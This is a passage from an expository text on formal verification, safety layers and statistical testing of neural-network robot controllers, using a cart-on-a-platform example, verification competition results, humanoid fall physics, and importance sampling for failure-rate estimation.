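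These limits are correct but too wide. For u to be −1, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while ReLU(x − 1) was 1, so the cart would have to be at the wall and at the edge simultaneously. Interval arithmetic overlooks that both terms depend on the same x. If we consider the two halves of the platform separately, we get the true range:

- When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is 0, so u = x.
- When x is between 1 and 2, u = x − (x − 1) = 1.

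So u is always between 0 and 1. A cart within a metre of the wall moves to the wall, and any other cart moves one metre closer. Either way, the cart is then at most a metre from the wall, and the wind moves it to at most 1 + w metres away. The cart is therefore certain to stay on the platform if and only if w never exceeds 1. If gusts can move it 1.1 metres, a cart at the edge falls off at the next such gust, and a cart at the wall falls off at the eleventh in a row.

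We understand this network completely, and it is the same in light and strong wind. But whether it is safe depends on how hard the wind can blow, which we have to measure.

### Exact solving

We can split any ReLU network into cases in the same way. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Two units have four combinations, and only two of them can occur on the platform. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

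In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids checking most of the combinations of on and off units. It treats the weights and the property as a system of equations and inequalities, and fixes a unit as on or off only when it cannot make progress otherwise. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property is that a network does not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

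Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 queries, with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a specific input for which the network violates the property, so anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

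These programs use every weight in the network, but nobody needs to know why it gives the advice it does. Delseny and colleagues therefore list explainability and verifiability as separate challenges. Secrecy still matters because a regulator needs the weights to run this kind of proof.

### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation is a compromise between interval arithmetic and exact solving. It keeps formulas in x where interval arithmetic keeps only numbers. For the cart, ReLU(x) is simply x, because x is never negative on the platform. ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2, and never below either x − 1 or 0. Subtracting these from x gives

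x/2 ≤ u ≤ 1 and u ≤ x

Therefore u and x − u are both between 0 and 1, which is all we need for the proof about the cart. This time we didn't have to split the platform into two halves.

In larger networks, the straight lines usually give somewhat loose bounds. The program then splits a few units into their on and off cases and computes new bounds for each case, a method called branch and bound. The program α,β-CROWN combines the two methods on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. It came first in the 2025 competition, which had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026, settling 94% of the 3,373 queries in the 24 main benchmarks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

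The table shows its 2026 results on five benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising objects indoors | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photos, older network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
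| Classifying photos, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. α,β-CROWN settled every query about a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 undecided for two transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark for those two networks excluded easy queries. Many robot foundation models are transformers with billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition, and engineers cannot currently verify them in this way. Part of the obstacle is their scale, which also makes them unreadable, although a readable program with billions of rules would probably be hard to verify too.

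The verification programs can also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers penalised the program NeuralSAT for 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. But the organisers can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. ACT may have a better method or a bug, and it is impossible to tell which from the score, because the benchmark's proposers had left out most queries with known counterexamples. The organisers eventually want each program to write out its proofs so that others can check them.

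### Following the whole loop

Most of these queries concern a single output of a network, but a robot's engineers usually want to know what happens over many cycles of the control loop. To find out, they can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a given time.

Suppose the cart starts anywhere on the platform and gusts never move it more than half a metre. After one step it is between 0 and 1.5 metres from the wall, after two steps between 0 and 1, and from the third step on between 0 and 0.5. This short calculation covers every starting position and every sequence of such gusts.

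For most real systems nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so programs compute a slightly larger set that is certain to contain it. The excess carries over into the next step and may grow. With interval arithmetic, the computed set for the cart in still air runs from −2 to 3 metres after one step and from −5 to 5 metres after two, although the real cart is at the wall by then.

Sasaki and colleagues report on a competition for proofs about whole control loops, in which four programs tried 12 benchmarks. The networks are small. The cruise control for a car has five layers of 20 units each, and the controller for docking a spacecraft has two layers of 256 units each. The benchmarks cover periods from less than a second to 40 seconds. One program, CORA, attempted 23 queries, proving 14 properties, refuting seven and leaving two undecided.

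The spacecraft was one of the undecided cases. It seemed to approach steadily in simulations, but the computed set grew until it was useless. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of starting values to 40% of the original in each of four dimensions. The proof therefore covers only about 2.6% of the starting states in the original problem.

Training can make a controller easier to verify without making it easier to read. One benchmark, in which a robot has to steer round an obstacle, includes two controllers with the same number of units. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the usual way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole ranges of states.

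Reachable sets cover a limited period. To prove something about all future time, engineers use functions of the system's state. A Lyapunov function falls at every step until the system reaches its goal. In still air, the cart's distance from the wall is a Lyapunov function, since every command reduces it until the cart arrives. A barrier function marks a boundary that the system never crosses from the inside. For the cart we can use B(x) = 2 − x, which is zero at the edge of the platform and negative beyond it. If gusts never exceed one metre and B is not negative now, it won't be negative at the next step either, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

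For more complicated robots, researchers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function, then verify that it has the required property everywhere. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition tested this. In one, which covered control tasks with two to six state variables, the leading programs confirmed six of the 12 proposed barrier-like functions and refuted the other six. In the other, two programs settled all 80 queries about the stability of a drone, proving 68. But that benchmark represented the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate its motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

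### The same networks with two pilots

One of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, VerticalCAS, resembles the cart in the wind. It is a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. In one query, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is sinking at 22.5 feet a second. The two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds.

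The pilot has some freedom in how to follow the advice. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot in the model can pull up with an acceleration of 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of gravity. CORA proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle value. With the same networks, it found a violation when the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closest together, even though this pilot also obeys every instruction.

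The cruise control benchmark depends on another driver in the same way. CORA proved that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, but in the model the car in front brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The proof does not cover emergency braking, which can be several times as hard.

In both cases the engineers know the controller exactly but have to measure or guess everything else. The pushing experiments showed how wrong a standard simulator can be even about a block on a laboratory table, and people are harder to model. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, note that a robot moving among pedestrians and other vehicles often does not know what they intend to do and may be unable to communicate with them.

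To be safe, engineers can assume the worst about the world, but then they may be unable to prove anything. If they allowed for gusts of three metres, no controller could keep the cart on the platform. If they assumed that pedestrians might sprint in any direction, a delivery robot could hardly leave the depot. So they choose limits that seem reasonable, and the proof is only as reliable as those limits. A hand-written controller would need the same assumptions. So when a network is small enough for a proof, the weakest premise is usually the model of the world.

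### Why camera images are hard

We could describe every possible sensor reading for the cart as "x between 0 and 2". For a kitchen robot with a camera, we would need a similar formula for every picture that could show a cook, and nobody has one.

Researchers usually replace this set with one they can define. They take a photo and allow every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount ε. In the transformer benchmark, ε is one shade out of 256. The resulting set includes speckled images that no camera would record, but leaves out nearly all the pictures that matter. When a cook changes a white apron for a black one, thousands of pixels change by perhaps 200 shades, so a proof based on a photo of the white apron doesn't cover the black one. The proof also assumes that the network was right about the original photo, which a person has to check.

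Another approach is to describe how the camera moves. In the benchmark on indoor objects, researchers used detailed 3D scans of rooms to work out how a picture changes when the camera shifts slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the shifts were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot moving at one metre a second travels over 3,000 times that distance between one frame of an ordinary camera and the next.

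Researchers can also train a generator, a network that produces pictures from a few numbers, and connect it to the controller. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a controller uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces the picture that the controller receives. The combined network has only four inputs, so ordinary methods work well on it. Several programs settled all 60 queries about whether the controller's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, proving 59 and refuting one.

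This result is also relevant to opacity, because it gives engineers a readable linear formula that summarises an unreadable network. The proof limits how far the network can depart from that formula within a given region, but it covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training photos included no wet taxiways at dusk, the proof probably doesn't cover them, because of a gap in the model of the world rather than in the controller.

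### Safety layers

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the learned controller by adding a safety layer, a simpler mechanism that can override or limit it. Suppose an unknown network with a billion weights now controls the cart. The safety layer checks each command before the motors receive it. If the command would leave the cart between 0 and 1 metre from the wall before the wind blows, the layer lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the command of the two-unit network, which always meets this condition. The cart therefore stays on the platform whatever the unknown network does, as long as gusts never exceed one metre. The proof is the same as before, but it doesn't involve the unknown network's weights.

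The two-unit network here is a trusted backup controller. It can be crude because it only has to keep the robot safe, not do the job well. But the layer must switch to the backup while it can still keep the robot safe. If the layer waited until the cart was 3.5 metres from the wall, the cart would already have fallen when the backup took over.

Simpler layers limit a robot's speed and force. A clutch that slips above a certain load caps the force of an arm regardless of the program. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy it carries into a collision to a quarter, because energy grows with the square of speed. In an article by John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal that Mint republished, Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, gave a similar reason for limiting his company's wheeled robots to walking speed and a weak grip.

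A protective stop halts the robot when somebody comes too close. The distance at which it has to start braking is

S = h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a)

where h is the person's speed, v is the robot's speed, T is the robot's reaction time and a is how hard it brakes. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stands still, and the other two are how far the robot travels. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, S is 1.31 metres.

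If the fridge door can hide a cook until he is half a metre away, a robot moving at that speed will stop too late. Solving the formula for v gives a maximum speed of about 0.34 metres a second past the fridge. The restaurant owner can work this out without knowing anything about the network, but she needs to know where people can appear, how fast they walk and how well the wheels grip. If a wet floor halves the braking, S at the original speed rises to 2.36 metres.

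A stop also depends on detecting the person. A simple laser scanner can stop the robot for anything within range, including crates and swinging doors, so plates will arrive late. More selective systems try to stop only for real hazards. Nvidia has announced one for humanoids, which the company says interprets sensor data and lets the robot keep working when conditions are safe. If a learned network interprets the data, the engineers have to establish that it recognises people reliably, and they face the problem of camera images again.

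Safety layers leave much of a robot's behaviour unpredictable. If her assumptions about the kitchen hold, the owner can be confident that the robot will not hit anyone at more than a certain speed, but she cannot predict which plates it will drop.

### Stopping a robot that stands on two legs

Protective stops work because most robots are harmless once they stop moving. A wheeled robot can cut its power, brake and stay where it is, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and when one loses power "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva says in Keilman's article. Makers told Keilman they knew of no serious injuries.

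We can estimate how quickly this happens by treating the robot as a weight on top of a stiff pole. If the pole is L metres long and leans at a small angle θ, gravity makes the lean grow according to

θ″ = (g/L)θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With L = 1, a robot that starts at rest with a lean of one degree leans by 30 degrees after about 1.3 seconds. If it weighs 80 kg and its centre of mass drops by a metre, the fall releases about 780 joules. The same robot rolling on wheels at one metre a second would have 40 joules, so cutting the power could do far more harm than a slow collision.

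A humanoid therefore needs a backup controller that keeps the motors running while it steadies itself, kneels or sits down. This is a much harder job than braking. In the simplest model of balance, a robot can come to rest without taking a step only if

d + s√(L/g)

is less than the length of foot in front of the ankle. Here d is how far its centre of mass is ahead of the ankle, and s is how fast it is moving forward. With 12 cm of foot and its weight directly over the ankle, the robot can be moving at up to about 0.38 metres a second. Above that speed it has to take a step, so it needs free floor in front of it, perhaps exactly where the cook is standing. On a wet floor the foot may slip, and the model no longer applies.

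The safety layer has to switch to the backup before the robot passes such limits. To ensure this, its designers need to know how hard somebody might bump into the robot and what it might be carrying, but not why the learned controller chose its last step. However, they can no longer rely on a single simple action that is safe in every situation. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization does not expect to publish a standard for the problem until mid-2028.

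A backup controller is also of limited use when the hardware fails, because it relies on the same joints as the learned controller. The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid that tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it cannot, the founder says, it is supposed to collapse onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. To check this, a buyer would want to see how far from its feet the robot lands in repeated trials.

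Other makers change the robot's body or its workplace. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Agility's humanoids already work at a car-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage.

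## Testing a controller without understanding it

Nobody can currently prove much about a robot foundation model with billions of parameters, so the people who build and buy such robots mostly rely on testing. A tester doesn't need to look at the program. She puts the robot in a situation, records whether it succeeds, and repeats this many times. From the results she can estimate how often the robot will fail and calculate how reliable that estimate is.

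### Counting clean runs

Suppose the restaurant's robot carries 300 plates to the dishwasher without dropping one. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the robot drops fewer than one plate in 100. The 95% means that a robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 runs.

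To show that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At one run a minute for ten hours a day, that takes 50 days. Showing a rate below one in a million would take one robot nearly 14 years. If the robot drops a single plate during testing, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs becomes roughly 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000.

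The runs also have to be independent. Suppose whether the robot slows down for a cook depends only on what the cook looks like. If the restaurant employs six cooks, 30,000 clean runs there amount to only six independent trials. By the same formula, six clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 39% among cooks in general.

### Eighteen successes out of twenty

Most learned robots fail often enough that testers report a success rate. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate of 68% would succeed in 18 or more of 20 runs only about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 99% would succeed in 18 or fewer about as rarely. The table shows how the range narrows with more runs.

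| Successes | Runs | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 | 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 | 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 180 | 200 | 85% to 94% |

Comparing two controllers takes even more runs. If one succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the other in 15, they may well be equally good, because two identical controllers would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. Large differences take fewer runs to detect. For example, the improvement after Cowling cut the pauses from his training recordings was large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

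In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute addressed these problems with unusual care. Large behavior models are controllers trained on demonstrations of many tasks, in this case about 1,700 hours of them. To find out whether this broad training helps, the team trained such a model further on each test task and compared it with a controller trained only on that task. They ran about 1,800 tests on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, usually with 50 real or 200 simulated runs per controller for each task and set of conditions.

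The testers running the real robots did not know which controller they were testing. A computer shuffled the order of the controllers, and the testers ran each one from the same starting arrangement of objects before moving on to the next arrangement. To recreate an arrangement, they laid a picture of it over the live camera image and shifted the objects until the two matched. The team also tried to choose tasks with success rates near 50%, since two controllers that nearly always succeed are hard to tell apart.

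Other staff then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, some of them from earlier rounds of the project, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. An error of that size hardly matters when half the runs fail, but it is too large to support a claim that a robot fails once in 1,000 runs. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), a later study, credits help from the same institute and again thanks one group for running evaluations and another for checking them.

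The broadly trained models did better overall, but the advantage was hard to see on single tasks. In ordinary simulated scenes, they were measurably better on only 3 of 16 tasks that had been part of their broad training. When the team changed the lighting, colours and camera positions, they were measurably better on 10 of the 16. The Toyota team warn that the results in many robotics papers may be noise, because the experiments use too few runs to detect effects of this size. Even with 50 runs per model, a test would detect a difference between true success rates of 50% and 70% only about half the time.

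Their results describe particular trained networks. Training again on the same data might produce a better or worse network, as it did for some of Cowling's controllers. The team say that measuring this variation too would have taken a lot of resources.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

When failures are rare and serious, the rule of three requires a great deal of testing. Researchers at the RAND Corporation used a figure of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive a driverless car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

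The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that it would take millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate safety by test driving alone. Even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, Paddock said, according to Automotive Fleet.

That is true of deaths but too pessimistic about crashes, which are far more common. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the rate for average American drivers as 1.9 crashes per million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read a similar figure of 1 million miles off RAND's graph, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to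 meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry, wide roads in Arizona would be little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in Boston in February.

Requiring a clean record is also a strict test, so failing it does not show that a car is worse than a human driver. A car exactly as safe as a human would average about three crashes in 1.6 million miles and would have none only 5% of the time. A car with a tenth of the human crash rate would pass about 74% of the time.

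A fleet in public use accumulates miles much faster than a test fleet does. If 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year, together they cover a billion. Most good evidence about deaths will therefore come after the public has started using the cars.

### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs on situations that the robot handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to find the difficult situations directly. One of their controllers kept a simulated humanoid standing from random starting joint positions, and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would need around 330,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 attempts used in training. Most testers would have stopped long before that and concluded that the humanoid never fell.

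Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the starting position alone, how likely the robot was to fall. The finished controller fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used earlier versions saved from the same training, which had fallen often and, they assumed, in similar ways. To test the finished controller, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the robot from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

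With the predictor, finding a fall took 33 attempts for the typical humanoid controller, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Finding a track where a simulated racing car hit a wall took 5 attempts instead of 1,000. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search for a humanoid's fall took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours.

They also tried a simpler method, replaying the starting positions that had made the robot fall during training. Making the typical humanoid fall this way took about 10,000 attempts. The method found no falls for one controller, although that controller did fall from other positions. It had apparently learned to cope with the positions that had made it fall before. A company that retests every new version on its list of old accidents could miss failures in the same way.

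Adaptive stress testing is a related method that chooses what happens during a run as well as how the run starts. At each step, a search program picks the disturbance w, such as a push or a movement by a bystander, and a simulator works out what the robot does. The program looks for a sequence that ends in failure and whose total

Σ log P(w(t))

is as high as possible, where P(w(t)) is the probability of each disturbance. This makes it prefer ordinary accidents to freakish ones. A cook who sprints at the robot with a tray over his face will certainly cause a collision, but the engineers learn more from one who steps back half a metre just as the wheels reach a damp patch.

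Both searches can find failures that an engineer can replay and try to fix. Neither measures how often the robot fails, since finding a fall in 33 carefully chosen attempts does not mean the robot falls once in 33. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. The finished humanoid might fall in a way that none of its earlier versions did, and the predictor would not direct the search toward it.

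### Weighting the difficult cases

Importance sampling turns a search of this kind into an estimate of the failure rate. Testers run the difficult situations more often than they occur in real life, then count each failure for correspondingly less. With n test runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ C_t × P(x_t)/Q(x_t)

where x_t is the situation in run t, P is how often it occurs in normal use, Q is how often the testers chose it, and C_t is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not.

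Suppose a cook steps out from behind the fridge on one run in 1,000, and the robot hits him one time in ten when he does. If the robot never hits anyone otherwise, its true collision rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers use a padded dummy and make it step out in half of their 1,000 test runs. They see about 50 collisions. They count each one as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, so their estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary testing, they would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 50 collisions.

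The weights give the correct collision rate only if P is accurate. If cooks actually step out on 1 run in 100, the true collision rate is 1 in 1,000, and the engineers' estimate is ten times too low, however many runs they do. To correct P, they would have to observe the kitchen and count how often cooks step out.

Engineers can also go wrong by too rarely testing a situation that they wrongly think is harmless. Suppose people in dark clothes appear in one normal run in 1,000, but the engineers include them in only one test run in 100,000. In 1,000 test runs, the engineers will almost certainly see nobody in dark clothes, so their estimate will leave out every failure that dark clothes cause. If one such failure did occur, it would have a weight of 100 and add ten percentage points to the estimate.

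Uesato and colleagues show that when chance still affects a run after it starts, the best Q picks each situation in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common but the robot is 100 times as likely to fail in one of them, Q picks that one ten times as often. Nobody knows the failure probabilities in advance, so they used their predictor's estimates. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 attempts for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000.

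Feng and colleagues applied the idea to traffic. They repeatedly simulated a driverless car covering 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The cars around it normally drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a trained network made one of them do something dangerous. Training this network was hard because almost nothing in ordinary driving comes close to a crash. The researchers therefore threw away the uneventful moments, which in one of their experiments made up 99.3% of the data.

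The driverless car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests in hostile traffic, roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from these tests agreed with the estimate from ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests to reach the precision Feng and colleagues had chosen, while their method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. They then ran a second car model in the same hostile traffic without adjusting anything, and needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation. They also drove a real car round two test tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its software.

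Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match what ordinary simulated traffic would give. Both methods will be wrong by the same amount if real drivers behave differently from the recorded ones, perhaps because they notice that a car has no driver and always gives way.

### What a simulation has to match

A robot can fall 100,000 times in a simulator without breaking anything, so most of these methods depend on simulators. But simulators can be badly wrong, as the pushed blocks showed.

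Jakobi (1997), who used simulations to evolve controllers for real robots, argues in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a crude simulation can be useful as long as it is accurate about the features of the world that the controller relies on. If a robot has only sonar, the simulation doesn't need to include the colour of the walls. The difficulty is stopping the controller from relying on features that exist only in the simulation.

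Jakobi's solution is to change those features at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that depends on them does badly on average. He also varies the features meant to be realistic, by roughly as much as he thinks they may be off. The changes have to happen between trials. In earlier work, he and his colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial, and some controllers learned to use it. These did well in the simulator but failed badly on the real robot.

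One of Jakobi's simulations trained a robot less than 6 cm wide to drive up a corridor, detect which side a lamp was on, and turn that way at the junction. The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and it did not contain a proper junction. The robot's sensors had a range of only about 8 cm, so Jakobi treated every stretch of wall as part of an endless straight corridor and filled in the rest at random. According to Jakobi, controllers that did reliably well in this simulation were also extremely robust on the real robot.

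This helps with training more than with testing. Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the robot does its job in the real world, even if it behaves differently than it did in the simulator. A tester who wants to forecast a failure rate also needs the simulator to reproduce the failures accurately. She may not know which features the controller relies on, since somebody else trained it, perhaps on camera images. If the restaurant's robot looks for white cloth, it will score very well in a simulator where every cook wears white.

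The Toyota team tested three of their tasks both on real robots and in simulation. They expected the simulated robots to do better, because a simulator has fewer uncertainties, yet on two of the tasks every controller did better in the real world. On one of these, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, whereas the people testing the real robots let them continue. When the team counted only the real robots' successes within the simulator's time limit, the success rate was similarly low, so the gap on this task probably had little to do with physics. The team have not yet explained the gap on the other task, putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table.

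A simulator that gets success rates wrong may still show which of two controllers is better. In the Toyota study, the broadly trained models with extra training on the task beat the single-task controllers in simulation and on real robots. But without the extra training, they tied with the single-task controllers in simulation but did worse on real robots in ordinary conditions. This is limited evidence about simulators in general, since the simulated comparison covered 16 tasks and the real one only three.

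### After an update or a move

These results apply to one version of the controller in the conditions that the testers sampled. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Defense Department, therefore calls for retesting such systems at intervals, or whenever something important changes. It predicts that performance will change after release because somebody updates the system or its circumstances change.

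Updating a controller can make earlier test results out of date. After the Toyota team finished their tests, they found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. They judged that repeating the real tests would cost too much, so they compared corrected and uncorrected models in a smaller simulated experiment. The correction made little difference in ordinary scenes and improved results in altered ones. The results of the 1,800 real runs apply only to the uncorrected models.

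The problem is worse for cars. Suppose a company updates its software every month and each car drives 10,000 miles a year. The company would need about 330,000 cars to collect 275 million miles on one version before the next update. In practice, engineers assume that a small update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged. They can often check this in a hand-written program by reading the changed code, but retraining a network may change every weight, so they have to rerun the tests, preferably adding some situations that the old version never encountered.

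Engineers can sometimes forecast a robot's collision rate at a new site without running new trials there. For example, they may know from the old site that the robot hits a cook one time in ten when he steps out from behind the fridge. If they count such moments on one run in 100 at the new restaurant, they can forecast a collision rate of 1 in 1,000. The calculation uses the weights from importance sampling with a new P. It works only for situations that they tested at the old site. If the new kitchen has a ramp and the old one didn't, they have no failure rate for the ramp to put into the formula.

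Changed conditions can also hide a fault. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, a robot controlled by a broadly trained model never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. When the team altered the lighting and colours, it moved normally. Engineers who tested only the altered scenes, reasonably assuming they were harder, would have missed the problem.

### Where looking inside helps

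A tester who knows something about how the controller works can choose better tests. Suppose people in dark clothes cross the robot's path on one run in 1,000, and it fails to slow down for half of them, so it fails on one run in 2,000. The owner needs about 6,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If an engineer has examined the network and suspects that it relies on white cloth, five runs with a dummy in a black apron give a 97% chance of exposing the fault.

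She could also have found it without looking inside the network, by changing one feature of the scene at a time. Testing 100 features with five runs each would take 500 runs, which is practical. But some faults appear only when two features change together, as Fei and colleagues found when they combined scene changes. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair five times would take almost 25,000 runs. Partial knowledge of the network is most valuable here because she can use it to choose which pairs to try first.

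Knowing which parts of a scene affect the network's output would also help her decide what a simulator has to get right. If shadows affect it, she will want realistic shadows, and if the pattern on the floor tiles doesn't, she can draw the tiles however she likes.

Testers do not always need full access to the network. Uesato and colleagues' predictor used only records of earlier versions and when they failed. A manufacturer could give such records to an outside tester without explaining anything. Agia's method for tracing behaviour back to training demonstrations also uses the network's weights. If every successful stop in front of a cook traces back to recordings of white aprons, the engineer has a good reason to try a black one. If she has misread the network, she has wasted only five runs.

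## Whether safety rules should require explanations

Engineers can test a robot without understanding its controller, and can sometimes prove limits on what it does. Many people still want explanations to be a legal or ethical requirement. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) collects examples from Microsoft, Google and campaign groups. It also cites the writer James Bridle, who proposed adding a law to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics saying that a robot must be able to explain itself to humans.

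For safety, the argument runs like this:

1. A robot may work near people only if somebody can foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody can foresee what a robot with a learned controller will do.
3. Nobody can foresee it because learned controllers are opaque.
4. Explanations remove the opacity.
5. The law should therefore require explanations.

Few writers in this debate accept every step of the argument. Some of the strongest critics of opaque systems deny that explanations make these systems transparent.

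### How much foresight safety needs

In *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, Grieman and Early (2023) give legal reasons for requiring foresight. Lawmakers can make developers liable for harm or have a regulator approve each system before use. Grieman and Early argue that in both cases the responsible person has to understand why the system makes its decisions and predict future ones with some accuracy. Courts also tend to blame people only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. In a case from 1856, a fire hydrant that had worked for 25 years flooded a property after an exceptionally severe frost, and the court did not hold its producer liable. If nobody could foresee anything a learned robot does, its makers might escape blame for every accident for the same reason.

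Billard and colleagues expect no regulator to approve robots for safety-critical work unless people can predict their behaviour, guarantee their performance, and explain and correct their failures. They say deep learning cannot currently meet these conditions when it uses no explicit model of the robot or the world. But they mention trials of fully driverless cars in certain cities, so some authorities evidently allow robots whose behaviour people cannot fully predict.

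Examiners license drivers who do the right thing in various situations, without examining the reasoning behind each decision, as *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a blog post by the technology company Galois based on a 2021 talk, points out. Asking a driver for reasons after an accident may not help much, because people often sincerely give explanations that the evidence does not support. However, an examiner can learn a lot from a short test because people resemble each other. A network might brake for a pedestrian in a white coat but not for one in a black coat, whereas a human learner who brakes for the first will almost certainly brake for the second.

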